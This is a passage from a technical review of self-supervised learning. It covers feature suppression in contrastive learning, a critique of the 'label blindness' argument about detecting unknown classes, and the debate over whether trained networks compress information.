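The alterations in the facial-expression experiment usually preserve a smile, so the poor result is more plausibly due to suppression by hair or background than to a lack of shared information.

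In the moving-digit table, the digit error is 16.8% when the views share only the digit. It rises to 88.8%, close to guessing, when they also share the background and position, even though the digit is still available to the network.

Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, studied such competition with three kinds of artificial images. For the first, they overlaid handwritten digits on ImageNet photographs. As they increased the number of distinct digits, SimCLR's features became better for recognising digits and much worse for recognising the objects in the photographs. A network trained with object labels was hardly affected.

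In the second, they put two digits on one canvas, kept one at 20 × 20 pixels and enlarged the other. These are the accuracies of a linear classifier on the small digit, with τ the temperature in the contrastive loss:

| Size of the other digit | Trained with labels | SimCLR, τ = 0.05 | SimCLR, τ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 20 | 99.1% | 97.8% | 98.7% |
| 50 × 50 | 99.2% | 96.5% | 87.5% |
| 60 × 60 | 99.1% | 88.5% | 24.9% |
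| 80 × 80 | 99.0% | 39.9% | 20.3% |

An untrained network scores about 16.5%, so at τ = 0.2 a linear classifier can barely recover the small digit. Lowering the temperature delays the drop in accuracy but does not prevent it. Accuracy on the large digit stayed above 97% throughout.

In the third, each image carried a random number in extra colour channels, which the alterations left untouched. A few bits were enough to ruin the features for recognising handwritten digits, and the same happened on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Larger batches and other contrastive losses did not solve the problem.

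So few bits can do so much damage because the batch size is limited. Lowering the contrastive loss raises an estimate of the information the views share, but the estimate cannot exceed log K, where K is the number of candidate views. In a batch of 1,024 images, each view has 2,047 candidates, so the limit is about 11 bits. A random ten-bit number narrows the 1,024 images to about two, so using the image content can lower the loss only a little further. Each additional bit halves the number of images that share the same number, and only doubling the batch size would offset this. Wang and colleagues' analysis assumes that training captures everything the views share, and these experiments show that this assumption can fail badly.

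Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, prove that better optimisation does not necessarily make a network keep a feature. They assume several independent features, each spread evenly over a sphere, and an unlimited number of images to tell apart. For any one of these features, a network can reach the lowest possible loss whether it distinguishes the feature's values or ignores them. This is because one evenly spread feature is enough to spread the outputs evenly, which is sufficient to minimise the loss.

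Robinson and colleagues also trained 33 networks on images that varied in colour, shape and texture, with ten values of each. Networks with a lower contrastive loss tended to make fewer errors on colour and more on shape and texture. Networks trained with a lower temperature in the loss learned shape and texture better but colour worse. To reduce this suppression, they proposed altering the features during training so that the network cannot rely on those it has already learned, and they report that this helped.

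A network can also drop features because it has too few outputs to represent them all. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (Xue, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) analyses a linear network with this limit. Many settings of the weights reach the lowest loss, and some of them keep the class feature. But the setting with the smallest weights keeps only the features that vary most, and standard training tends towards such simple solutions. The class feature can therefore disappear if background varies more than class.

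A wider network should then help. Xue and colleagues added one random bit to CIFAR-100 images and found that accuracy on the 100 classes rose with network width, from 11.67% at width 4 to 34.11% at width 64 and 38.51% at width 128. Part of this gain may reflect a more capable network, since wider networks often do better even without random bits. Xue and colleagues also prove that the simplest solution drops the class feature, however large the output is, if every image has its own irrelevant feature and the alterations disturb the class feature but leave the irrelevant one intact.

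### What later work adds

These older studies use "suppression" for two different conditions. Robinson and colleagues say a network suppresses a feature if its outputs have the same distribution whatever the feature's value, so that they carry no information about it. In *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) choose a set of target features and measure how well a weighted sum of the outputs predicts each one. They count any remaining error as suppression, even if a nonlinear rule could recover the feature perfectly, so almost every real network would meet their definition. Chen and colleagues' experiments used linear classifiers, so they show suppression only in this second, weaker sense. Accuracy close to that of an untrained network makes a real loss of information likely but doesn't prove it.

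Wu and colleagues also propose a new loss. It takes the ratio between how much the features vary across images and how much they vary across views of one image, and sums this ratio over all directions. They pretrained a network on images of white blood cells, then used labels to adapt it to diagnosing a rare leukaemia. They report better results than the self-supervised baselines in every experiment. The medical result is weak evidence about what the frozen features contained, because the held-out group had only 24 patients and adapting the network changes its features.

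Recent experiments confirm that the basic problem persists with newer training code. When *Zero-Flow Encoders* (2026) put a different watermark in the corner of each CIFAR-10 image, SimCLR's loss quickly fell to zero. It fell much more slowly without the watermarks. Ordinary images can also contain shortcuts. *Self-Supervised Learning from Structural Invariance* (2026) notes that when the alterations are weak, simple pixel statistics are enough to match the views.

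*Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026), a study of audio recordings, argues that the make-up of a batch determines which attribute a network learns. Robinson and colleagues had given a theoretical reason for this. If all the images in a comparison have the same value of some feature, every network that minimises the loss on those comparisons suppresses that feature. For example, if every face in a batch is happy, recording happiness does not help the network find the matching view.

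This matters for detecting unknown classes because a network pretrained only on known classes never compares them with unknown ones. For example, if wrinkled noses appear mainly in disgusted faces, and the pretraining photographs contain no disgusted faces, nose wrinkling hardly varies and is of little use for matching. The network may still represent it by accident, as part of a more general feature of the nose.

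### Contrastive, rotation and reconstruction tasks

Other pretext tasks favour different information. A contrastive loss falls when the network encodes features that are the same in both views of an image but differ between images. Hair colour is one example, provided the augmentations don't change it. Once a few such features are enough to match the two views, encoding more lowers the loss very little.

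Rotation prediction has only four possible answers, which carry 2 bits of information if they are equally common. A minimal sufficient representation would keep only those 2 bits. To predict the rotation of a face, a real network has to compute much more, such as where the eyes and mouth are, and some of that may remain in its features. But it can solve the task without distinguishing happy faces from angry ones, because both have their eyes above their mouth. On aerial photographs with no natural top, even a perfect network could do no better than chance, so a network may learn little from the task.

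Reconstruction seems less likely than contrastive learning to drop features, because the network has to reproduce the whole image. In Chen and colleagues' experiment with random bits, a variational autoencoder degraded far less than contrastive networks of the same size. Recording the random number does not help the autoencoder draw the digit, so it has to learn the digit too. This is a single comparison on simple images, and Chen and colleagues present reconstruction only as a possible direction.

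A reconstruction loss also favours the features that account for most of the pixel error. Suppose hair covers 3,000 pixels of a photograph and the mouth covers 200. An error of 0.1 in the brightness of the hair adds 3,000 × 0.1² = 30 to the squared error, while an error of 0.3 in the brightness of the mouth adds only 200 × 0.3² = 18. An autoencoder with room for one more feature would therefore reduce its loss more by encoding the hair, even if the label depends on the mouth. The information that the network does keep may be hard to extract. For example, the masked-prediction network scored below MoCo v3 with a linear classifier but above it after partial retraining.

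Combining tasks can help, as Wang and colleagues' added reconstruction term suggests, but it isn't guaranteed to. Robinson and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding an autoencoder to contrastive learning prevented the suppression of some features but harmed others.

### Why many labels survive anyway

Self-supervised features are still very useful, so these failures can't be the rule. Tian and colleagues trained a network using a set of alterations chosen to reduce shared information, and a linear classifier on its frozen features reached 73.0% on ImageNet. The same kind of network trained with all the labels scored 76.1%. Their features were also a better starting point than supervised ones for locating objects in two other collections, with average precision of 57.6 against 53.5 on one and 42.5 against 41.6 on the other. The researchers retrained the network with labels for those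 two tests, so the scores measure how well it adapts and not what the frozen features held.

The artificial datasets are also a harsher test than most photographs, and Chen and colleagues concede that many of their images are not realistic. When they placed eight digits of equal size on a canvas during pretraining, SimCLR's features still identified single digits about 99% of the time. Suppression became severe when one feature was much larger or easier to learn than the other.

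Self-supervised objectives tend to keep the features that predict common labels, because those labels stay the same when the image is altered. A dog is still a dog after a crop, a flip or a change of colour. In Luthra and colleagues' terms, such a label depends mostly on stable functions. This is partly by design, since engineers choose alterations that leave the classes they care about intact. Tian and colleagues found the best crop and colour settings by measuring accuracy on ImageNet labels, so labels guided the pretraining even though the network wasn't trained on them. Luthra and colleagues similarly adjusted the crops for faces, raising the minimum size from 8% of the image to 20% to preserve more of the facial structure.

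## The argument that an unrelated pretext task leaves no label information

Information about many labels survives pretraining because the pretext task happens to require it too. Yang and colleagues analyse the case where the pretext task and the labels share no information. Their label blindness theorem shows that an ideal network then keeps no information about the labels, and they conclude that any detector built on its features must fail.

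### The premises

The theorem assumes the following:

- The input x consists of two independent parts, x₁ and x₂, so I(x₁; x₂) = 0. For face photographs, x₁ could be the person's identity and x₂ the expression.
- The pretext task depends on x₁ alone. Its target y₁ could be the person's name.
- The labels depend on x₂ alone. The label y₂ could be "happy" or "angry".
- Training reaches a minimal sufficient representation z, which has the lowest loss L = I(x; z) − βI(z; y₁) of all representations sufficient for y₁.

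The conclusion is that I(x₂; z) = 0, and therefore I(y₂; z) = 0.

Independence is hard to satisfy. If some people smile more often than others, a network that records who is in the photograph also records something about the expression. Minimality is an idealisation. In their later paper, *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that training seeks the minimal sufficient representation "under idealized conditions" and that full compression may not occur in practice.

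### A short proof

The published proof divides the candidate representations into those that depend only on x₁, only on x₂, or on both, and rules out the last two groups. It rules out the third group by assuming that a representation that depends on both parts must carry information about x₂, which is not always true. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are independent fair coin flips and z records whether they match, then z depends on both flips but gives no information about either one alone.

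The theorem is still correct, and a shorter argument avoids the problem:

1. As before, I(x; z) = I(z; y₁) + I(x; z | y₁). The last term is the superfluous information, or surplus.
2. Every sufficient representation has the same I(z; y₁), so only the surplus can differ. Setting z = y₁ gives a sufficient representation with no surplus. Any representation with the lowest loss must therefore also have I(x; z | y₁) = 0.
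3. Since x₂ is part of x, it follows that I(x₂; z | y₁) = 0.
4. The chain rule for mutual information gives I(x₂; z) ≤ I(x₂; y₁) + I(x₂; z | y₁). The first term on the right is zero because y₁ depends only on x₁, which is independent of x₂. The second is zero by step 3.

The label y₂ is computed from x₂, so z carries no information about it either.

### Four people and three expressions

Take four people and three expressions, with all twelve combinations equally common. Happiness and anger are the known expressions and disgust is the unknown one. A network pretrains on the known photographs, and its pretext task is to name the person. With β = 2, the loss for each possible representation is:

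| What z records | I(x; z) | I(z; y₁) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 |
| Expression | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 |
| Identity | 2 bits | 2 bits | −2 |
| Identity and expression | 3 bits | 2 bits | −1 |

Recording identity alone gives the lowest loss. Adding the expression costs one more bit and does not help to name the person.

Suppose the network also records only identity when it processes a disgusted face. Each person then accounts for a quarter of the known photographs and a quarter of the unknown ones. A detector can only give each person a score, say 1, 2, 3 and 4. Pairing a random unknown photograph with a random known one gives 16 equally likely combinations. The unknown photograph scores higher in six, lower in six and the same in four. If ties count as half, AUROC is (6 + 2)/16 = 50%. Every other scoring rule also gives 50%, because known and unknown photographs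 have the same distribution of scores.

This result depends on identity and expression being independent. Suppose two of the people appear only with disgusted faces and the other two only with happy or angry ones. If z distinguishes all four people, a detector can flag the two unfamiliar people and reach an AUROC of 100%, even if z does not encode expression itself. Yang and colleagues accept that unlabelled detectors often do well when the unknown images come from a different dataset, because other features then distinguish those images.

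### From known classes to unknown ones

The toy calculation assumed that the network treats a disgusted face like any other. Yang and colleagues try to derive that assumption from the training data in two steps.

The paper's Lemma 3.2 correctly states that selecting photographs by x₂ does not change the distribution of x₁. If we keep only the happy and angry photographs, each person still accounts for a quarter of them. The pretext task therefore remains unrelated to expression, and the theorem applies to the known photographs.

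Their further result, Corollary 3.3, is that a network trained on the known photographs has I(x₂; z) = 0 across the whole population, including the unknown classes. This second step has a gap. The objection below is based on the paper's definitions and is not a published criticism.

The training loss depends only on the outputs of the encoder, the network that computes z, for known photographs. An encoder could output the person's identity for a happy or angry face and a fifth value for any disgusted face. On the training data, it gives the same outputs as the encoder that always outputs identity. Its representation has the same 2 bits and the same loss of −2, so it is equally minimal and sufficient. But a detector that flags the fifth value catches every disgusted face without a false alarm, so its AUROC is 100%. Over all twelve combinations of person and expression, z carries about 0.92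 bits of information about expression.

An encoder can therefore ignore the difference between the known expressions and still react to a new one. An extra assumption closes the gap:

p(z | x₁, x₂) = p(z | x₁) for every x₁ and every x₂, known or unknown.

This assumption means that, for a given person, changing the expression never changes the distribution of z, even if the new expression was absent from training. If independence also holds, then I(x₂; z) = 0 over the whole population and the AUROC is 50%.

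An engineer could make the assumption true by hiding x₂ from the network, for example by covering the eyebrows and mouth in every photograph. Pretraining on unlabelled photographs of every expression would also avoid the gap, because the theorem would then apply directly to the whole population. Without either step, whether the assumption holds depends on how the network generalises. It is somewhat plausible, because a network that has learned to match faces by their hair may also respond little to an unfamiliar mouth. But training never penalises a response to a feature absent from the data, and even a small response could move z away from the known examples. A distance score might detect that shift.

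The gap matters in the facial-expression experiment because the networks pretrained without labels saw only the known expressions. The theorem alone does not predict the near-chance result. Either the networks also responded little to the withheld expressions, or they responded in a way that the distance scores did not detect.

### Which pretext tasks fit the theorem

Rotation prediction fits the premises about the task very well. The program chooses each rotation at random, so the target is independent of everything in the original photograph. Provided the rotation is recognisable, x₁ is the rotation and x₂ is the upright image. The minimal sufficient representation is just the 2 bits of the rotation, so it contains no information about facial expression, but it also contains none about whether the image shows a cat or an aeroplane. Since test images are normally upright, z would be the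 same for all of them, and every detector that uses z would have an AUROC of 50%.

Real networks do better than that. Yang and colleagues tested a rotation-trained network that reached an AUROC of about 71% on held-out classes of CIFAR-10. Either its representation was not minimal, or it responded to classes absent from training. In both cases, it differed from the ideal network that Corollary 3.3 describes.

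Contrastive learning usually does not fit the premises. Its target is the other view of the same image, and ordinary crops and colour changes leave a smile visible in both views. The target therefore depends on expression as well as on identity. For this situation Federici and colleagues prove an inequality that points the other way. If z₁ is the representation of view v₁, and v₂ is the other view, then:

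I(v₁; y | z₁) ≤ I(v₁; v₂ | z₁) + I(v₁; y | v₂)

The left side is the label information in the first view that z₁ loses. The first term on the right is the information that the views share but z₁ loses, and the last term is the label information that the second view lacks. If both views show the expression equally well and z₁ is sufficient for predicting the second view, both terms on the right are zero, so z₁ keeps all the label information.

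An ideal contrastive network would thus retain facial expressions under these alterations, though a real one can still lose them through feature suppression. Yang and colleagues argue that a network discards whatever is irrelevant to its objective, even without assumptions about multiple views. But label information is relevant to the objective if both views contain it.

Yang and colleagues accept reconstruction as an exception, because every part of the input matters when the target is the entire image. But practical autoencoders compress their input, and Federici and colleagues note that as a variational autoencoder compresses more strongly, it is not guaranteed to retain information about a particular label. Whether it does depends on how well the label aligns with the network's inductive biases.

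### Imperfect compression

The proof also shows what happens when the premises hold only approximately. Steps 3 and 4 combine into a bound that requires neither independence nor minimality:

I(x₂; z) ≤ I(x₂; y₁) + I(x; z | y₁)

The representation z can contain information about x₂ either because x₂ is related to the pretext target (the first term) or because z contains more information than is needed to predict that target (the surplus).

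Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, had already proved this for the independent case. They call a variable n a nuisance for a task y if the two are independent, and they show that a sufficient representation satisfies:

I(z; n) ≤ I(z; x) − I(x; y)

The right side is the surplus. The proof is short. Because n and y are independent, the bits of z used to encode one cannot also count as information about the other. The label blindness theorem is the special case in which y is the pretext target, n is expression, and the surplus is zero.

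A small amount of surplus information can undo the theorem's guarantee. In the toy case, a network that records the 2 bits of identity plus one suitable surplus bit could detect every disgusted face, since telling known from unknown never takes more than 1 bit. A real network with hundreds of features could easily hold that extra bit. Experiments are needed to tell whether training removes it.

The bound does not show that the surplus is useful. Achille and Soatto prove that when the input determines the task's answer, some nuisance accounts for the whole surplus. That nuisance could be the expression, but it could equally be the lighting or the image grain.

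They also analyse networks layer by layer. If the last layer is still sufficient for the task, it is at least as insensitive to nuisances as the layers before it. A narrow layer, or one with added noise, limits how much nuisance information can pass through. Earlier layers may therefore still contain information about expression that is missing from the last layer.

### Near-independence and Fano's inequality

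Yang and colleagues use "approximate label blindness" to mean that the mutual information is close to zero but not zero. They argue from Fano's inequality that predictions are then wrong too often to be reliable. The inequality supports this inference, but not the reverse one from poor detection to low information.

How high the error must be depends on the question. Suppose there are seven equally common expressions and z carries 0.1 bit about which one a photograph shows. With P(e) again the error rate and H_b(e) its entropy, Fano's inequality gives:

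H_b(e) + P(e) log₂ 6 ≥ log₂ 7 − 0.1 ≈ 2.71

The smallest error rate that satisfies this is about 71%, so even the best classifier names the right expression at most about 29% of the time. That is poor, but it is twice the accuracy of guessing, which is about 14%.

A detector has a simpler task, telling known from unknown. If half the photographs are unknown and z carries 0.1 bit about which half a photograph belongs to, the inequality reduces to H_b(e) ≥ 0.9, which allows an error rate as low as 32%, or 68% accuracy. A single on/off feature reaches this limit if it is on for 68% of unknown photographs and 32% of known ones. Its AUROC is also 68%, not far below the labelled baseline's 70.8% in the facial-expression experiment.

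The same calculation gives the best possible accuracy for other amounts of information:

| Information about known or unknown | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 bits | 50% |
| 0.007 bits | 55% |
| 0.1 bits | 68% |
| 0.53 bits | 90% |
| 1 bit | 100% |

To guarantee that no detector exceeds 55% accuracy, we would have to show that z carries no more than about 0.007 bits, so a claim that the information is "close to zero" must say how close. Features that are nearly useless for distinguishing seven expressions could still support a detector that is clearly better than chance.

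### Some label is always lost, but perhaps not an important one

Yang and colleagues also draw a broader conclusion, that no single unlabelled method can detect unknown classes for every possible set of labels. For this they rely on the No Free Generalization theorem of Federici and colleagues. It states that if a representation z′ keeps less information about the input than another representation z, there is a label that z helps to predict and z′ does not. A corollary compares z′ with the input itself. If the input is discrete and z′ discards any information about it, there is a label y with:

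I(y; x) > I(y; z′) = 0

The proof constructs this label from the information missing from z′. The label is a variable y that is independent of z′ and that, together with z′, is enough to recover x. Achille and Soatto had shown that such a variable always exists. In the toy case, z′ is the person's identity, so y is the expression, which is a label people care about.

In other cases the missing variable is trivial. Suppose z′ stores a photograph perfectly except for the last binary digit of one pixel's brightness, and that this digit is random noise. The label "the digit is 1" satisfies the theorem, yet z′ still holds everything required to recognise expressions, people and objects. The theorem guarantees that a compressed representation loses information about some label, but not that the label is one people use.

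The two papers' definitions also differ, because Yang and colleagues consider only labels that the input fully determines, while the variable constructed by Federici and colleagues can be partly random. Suppose there are four equally likely photographs and z′ records only whether the photograph is number 1. A label independent of z′ must have the same distribution on photograph 1 as on the other three. If the photograph determines the label, the label has a single value on photograph 1 and must have that value on the others too, so it does not distinguish between the photographs. Federici and colleagues' construction avoids this by giving photograph 1 a random value. The difference matters little for large collections of images, where one can usually divide the images that share a value of z′ almost evenly between two labels.

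Federici and colleagues used the theorem only to support their point that safe compression needs an assumption about the later task. They assume that two views contain the same label information. The theorem does rule out a compressed representation that keeps the information needed to predict every possible label. An engineer with a specific set of labels only needs to know whether the chosen pretext task preserves information about those labels.

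### Whether unknown classes can be ruled out

A blind detector does harm only if inputs from unknown classes arrive. Yang and colleagues argue that this risk is unavoidable. In Theorem 4.1, they consider a finite training set drawn at random from a population with at least two classes, and state that the probability that a new random input belongs to a class missing from the training set "is always greater than 0".

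This is true on average over training sets, but not for every training set. If a training set is ten random photographs from a population with three equally common expressions, there is about a 94.8% chance that it contains all three. The probability that a new photograph shows a missing expression is then zero. In nearly all the other sets, one expression is missing, and that probability is one in three. The average over all training sets is about 1.7%.

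The published proof supports only the statement about averages. It assumes that the probability is zero for every training set, then derives a contradiction from the fact that every draw could come from the same class. This shows that some training sets are incomplete, but many others may contain every class.

The average has a name, the expected missing mass, and Berend and Kontorovich (2011), in *The Missing Mass Problem*, calculate how fast it shrinks. If class s has probability pₛ, the average probability of an unseen class after t random draws is:

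Σₛ pₛ(1 − pₛ)ᵗ

With n classes and t random draws, where t is greater than n, the average chance that the next draw belongs to an unseen class is at most n/(et), where e ≈ 2.718, however common or rare the classes are. The facial-expression collection has seven classes and 28,709 training photographs. If these were a random sample of all faces with those seven expressions, the average chance that a new photograph shows an unseen expression would be at most about 0.009%, or one in 11,000.

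Berend and Kontorovich prove, however, that the missing mass can shrink arbitrarily slowly when there are infinitely many classes. It can still be estimated as the share of examples whose class appears exactly once, a method from Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking. If five of 1,000 photographs are each the only one of their class, the estimated chance that the next photograph shows a new class is 0.5%.

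All these figures assume random sampling. Yang and colleagues point out that real datasets are almost never random samples, least of all with respect to time. Even a very large dataset of diseases assembled today cannot include diseases that emerge later. This practical argument is stronger than the theorem, but the researchers recognise that it has limits. No new types of Second World War aircraft will appear, so a dataset of those aircraft can reduce the risk to effectively zero.

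*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves that detection is not learnable in general if nothing rules out overlap, meaning a region of inputs where the known and unknown data both have positive probability density. A missing class does not necessarily resemble the known ones, although Yang and colleagues present this theorem as a result about overlapping data. If each input determines its own label, as Yang and colleagues assume, no input can belong to both groups. Known and unknown photographs are then always different images, and they coincide only in a representation that discards the difference.

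Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that no algorithm can learn to separate known from unknown inputs in every case if the only assumption is that the two never overlap. Any finite set of known examples is compatible with infinitely many ways of dividing the remaining inputs into known and unknown.

Detection becomes learnable if one also assumes that the two groups lie more than a fixed distance τ apart. Garov and Chaudhuri's method accepts an input only if no arrangement compatible with the known examples could make it unknown. With a gap of τ, it accepts every input within τ of a known example and flags the rest, which is a nearest-neighbour rule with k = 1. If the known data occupy a region of limited size, one can also state in advance how many examples are enough.

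Garov and Chaudhuri note that such a gap may exist in the features of a suitably trained network. In the toy case, the encoder that always outputs identity leaves no gap, because it gives a disgusted face the same z as a happy photograph of the same person, so collecting more known photographs cannot help. The encoder with the fifth value leaves a gap, and the nearest-neighbour rule then detects every disgusted face.

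## Whether trained networks compress as the argument assumes

The label blindness theorem describes an ideal network that keeps only what its pretext task needs, but real networks may keep much more. Most research on whether they do has studied networks trained with labels, and the results conflict, partly because researchers use "compression" to mean several different things.

### The compression debate

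*Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) gives the best-known evidence for the theorem's premise. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained small networks, with up to seven hidden layers narrowing from 12 neurons to 2, to sort 4,096 binary patterns into two classes. To track the information in each layer, they divided each neuron's output range into 30 equal intervals and treated outputs in the same interval as identical.

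The layers gained information about the label in a short first phase, then lost information about the input in a much longer second phase. They ended at or near the theoretical limit of the information bottleneck, close to the minimal sufficient representation that the theorem requires. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the second phase to stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which computes each update from a random sample of the data. Once the error is small, sampling noise dominates the updates and the weights drift at random. If they are right, compression needs no explicit penalty, and self-supervised training might produce it too.

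Saxe and colleagues (2018) found that networks compressed when their neurons used tanh, the function in the original experiment, which levels off at −1 and 1. Networks did not compress with ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, and which is much more common in image networks. Saxe and colleagues also saw compression when they used the whole dataset for every update, which removes the sampling noise, and in a tanh network that had badly overfitted. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) reviews these and later results.

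Gabrié, Manoel and colleagues (2018), in *Entropy and mutual information in models of deep neural networks*, studied larger networks on synthetic data. They constrained the weights so that they could calculate the information in each layer with a formula from statistical physics. According to Geiger, their networks with a mixture of linear and ReLU layers did compress, sometimes after a short initial rise. But the compression did not coincide with improvements on new data, and Gabrié and colleagues concluded that the relationship between compression and generalization "remains elusive". Of the 20 studies Geiger tabulates, five found no compression and nine had mixed results.

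### Why I(x; z) is hard to measure

Suppose x is a number between 0 and 1 and a network outputs z = x/1000. The outputs lie close together, but multiplying them by 1,000 recovers x exactly. Each decimal place of x carries about 3.3 bits, and x has infinitely many decimal places, so the mutual information I(x; z) is infinite. It is also infinite for most networks with continuous inputs and features and no added noise.

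One can instead treat the N images in a dataset as the whole population. Almost any choice of weights then gives every image its own z, so I(x; z) = log₂ N throughout training. For Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby's 4,096 patterns, that is 12 bits in every layer. Strictly speaking, their networks lost no information about the input, and the measured fall in I(x; z) came from grouping activations into intervals.

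Take one tanh neuron and four equally common images, for which the neuron's inputs are −2, −1, 1 and 2. Later in training, the weights are three times as large:

| | Neuron outputs | Intervals occupied (of 30) | Measured information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | −0.964, −0.762, 0.762, 0.964 | 4 | 2 bits |
| Late | −0.99999, −0.995, 0.995, 0.99999 | 2 | 1 bit |

The four outputs still differ, but pairs of them now share an interval. ReLU outputs have no upper limit, so they tend to spread over more intervals as the weights grow, and the measured information rises.

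Other researchers add Gaussian noise ε with a fixed standard deviation σ to the features before measuring. For a single Gaussian feature with standard deviation s, this gives:

I(x; z + ε) = ½ log₂(1 + s²/σ²)

With σ = 0.1, shrinking s from 1 to 0.1 lowers the result from 3.3 bits to 0.5 bits. A Mahalanobis score would not change, because it divides by the spread of the features.

The problem also affects the bound on imperfect compression, I(x₂; z) ≤ I(x₂; y₁) + I(x; z | y₁). If the pretext target has finitely many values, as in rotation prediction, and I(x; z) is infinite, the surplus I(x; z | y₁) is infinite too. The bound then allows z to contain any amount of information about expression.

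Rounding the features makes the surplus finite, but it can still be large. Geiger cites a convolutional network in which reducing each neuron's output to one of two values still gave nearly every image its own code. Distinct codes are only weak evidence of useful information, since a serial number also distinguishes every image but contains no information about expression.

Networks with discrete outputs avoid the measurement problem, and Geiger describes two such studies. In one, neurons switched on at random with probabilities set by their inputs, so the researchers could calculate I(x; z) exactly. This quantity rose during training, and no compression phase appeared even when they added a bottleneck penalty. In the other, weights and outputs could only be +1 or −1, and the networks compressed while fitting the labels, not in a separate phase afterwards.

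### Clusters, rank and recoverable detail

Geiger concludes that most measured compression is compatible with a geometric change in which the feature vectors shrink or cluster. *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning* (Adilova, Petzka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether tight clusters and low information occur together. The study trained about 500 models with labels, covering eight architectures and five image and text datasets.

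Each model contained real noise, which kept the mutual information finite. In one group, the network learned how much noise to add for each input, and the loss penalised information about the input beyond the label. In the other group, Gaussian dropout multiplied the features by random factors. The researchers measured how loose the clusters were by dividing the variance within classes by the squared distance between class centres.

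Tighter clusters tended to go with more information. The rank correlation between information and looseness was −0.75 on training data and −0.83 on test data in the first group, and −0.46 on training data in the second. But the sign varied across three sets of dropout models that ranged from underfitting to overfitting, with correlations of −0.54, 0.27 and 0.37. Adilova and colleagues suspect that a third factor, perhaps how well a model generalises, influences both quantities, and they caution that the estimates depend on the estimator. Even so, a network could group all happy faces into one tight cluster and still record who is in each photograph.

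Compression can also mean low rank, where the feature vectors occupy fewer dimensions than the representation has. In *To Compress or Not to Compress*, a review of information theory in self-supervised learning, Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun (2023) note that contrastive training can cause this. If happy and angry faces differed only along one direction, the difference would be lost if that direction collapsed completely, but not if the variance along it only shrank. Practical measures of rank often don't separate these cases because they count only the directions needed to explain, say, 98% of the variance. A direction with 1% of the variance may fall outside that count and still determine the label.

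A third meaning of compression is loss of recoverable detail. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, measured this loss in nine convolutional networks trained with ImageNet labels. A convolutional layer computes each output from a small patch of its input. For each layer, they fitted a linear decoder on 40,000 patches to reconstruct a patch from the layer's output, then calculated R², the share of the variance that the decoder recovered, on 8,000 other patches.

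In seven of the nine networks, R² started near 1.0 and fell to 0.1–0.4 by the final layer that reads more than one position at a time. In the other two, MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B0, it was 0.66 and 0.79 at that layer.

Training explains little of this decline. The researchers replaced each layer's weights with random ones and repeated the test, adding four networks trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The average difference in R² between trained and random weights ranged from −0.103 to +0.039. Trained weights preserved less in ten of the 13 networks, usually by a small margin. The number of directions of variation that a layer has to fit into its outputs predicted R² better than training did. Layers with at least as many outputs as directions had an R² near 1, however deep they were.

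Spiridonov and colleagues measured each layer against its own input, so their figures do not measure how much of the original image reaches the end of the network. The figures are also lower bounds, because larger decoders recovered more from the narrow layers. R² gives most weight to the directions that vary most. If expression accounts for 1% of the variance, a layer could lose it completely and still have an R² of 0.99.

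### What could compress a self-supervised network

All three measures come mainly from networks trained with labels. For self-supervised networks, Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun describe a disagreement about what they should keep:

- The infomax principle favours as much mutual information as possible between the representations of two views. It includes no penalty on I(x; z), so a network can satisfy it by keeping everything.
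- The multiview bottleneck also removes what only one view contains. It assumes that either view is almost enough for the later task, so that I(y; v₂ | v₁) and I(y; v₁ | v₂) are both close to zero.
- Where that assumption fails, Wang and colleagues' remedy applies, which is to raise the information each representation keeps about its own view.

Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun think the multiview assumption becomes less suitable as a single network serves more tasks. They also observe that most self-supervised methods use only the infomax principle, which makes it puzzling that contrastive features seem compressed.

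Their explanation is that the network learns its own target. They start from a lower bound on the shared information, in which q is the network's prediction of one representation from the other:

I(z₁; z₂) ≥ H(z₁) + E[log q(z₁ | z₂)]

With labels, the corresponding entropy term is H(y), which training cannot change, so the network can only improve its predictions. Without labels, the network can also make z₁ easier to predict by shrinking the features that differ between views. The entropy term H(z₁) opposes this shrinking and prevents all the features from collapsing to a constant.

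A simple case shows how far the shrinking goes. Suppose the features are independent Gaussians, and the network predicts that each feature has the same value in both views, give or take an error of variance s². For a feature with variance v and correlation λ between views, the bound contains:

½ ln v − v(1 − λ)/s²

This is largest when v = s² / (2(1 − λ)). A very stable feature with λ = 0.99 gets a variance of 50s², one with λ = 0.9 gets 5s², and one that the alterations scramble completely gets 0.5s². The scrambled feature has a hundredth of the most stable one's variance, but it does not disappear, because ln v falls without limit as v approaches zero.

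So image alterations mainly shrink the features they disturb, such as hair colour under random recolouring. They do little to shrink the features they leave intact, such as a smile, which is more likely to weaken through feature suppression. Real contrastive losses also enforce the entropy term less strictly than this bound does, so a suppressed feature can collapse completely.

Having few outputs can add to the suppression, as Spiridonov and colleagues' results with narrow layers suggest. Regularisation, meaning extra terms that restrain the weights or features, can increase or reduce compression. Geiger reports that weight decay, a penalty on large weights, caused compression in ReLU networks that on average showed none without it. VICReg, a self-supervised method covered by Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun, counters compression by penalising correlations between features and any feature whose standard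 deviation falls below a threshold.

A newer regulariser called SIGReg pushes the features towards independent Gaussians with equal variance. Domb (2026), in *Why Self-Supervised Encoders Want to Be Normal*, derives this preference from the information bottleneck:

1. For a task with K possible answers, the ideal representation of an image is the list of their K probabilities.
2. Without labels, there is no reason to favour one list over another, so Domb treats all of them as equally likely.
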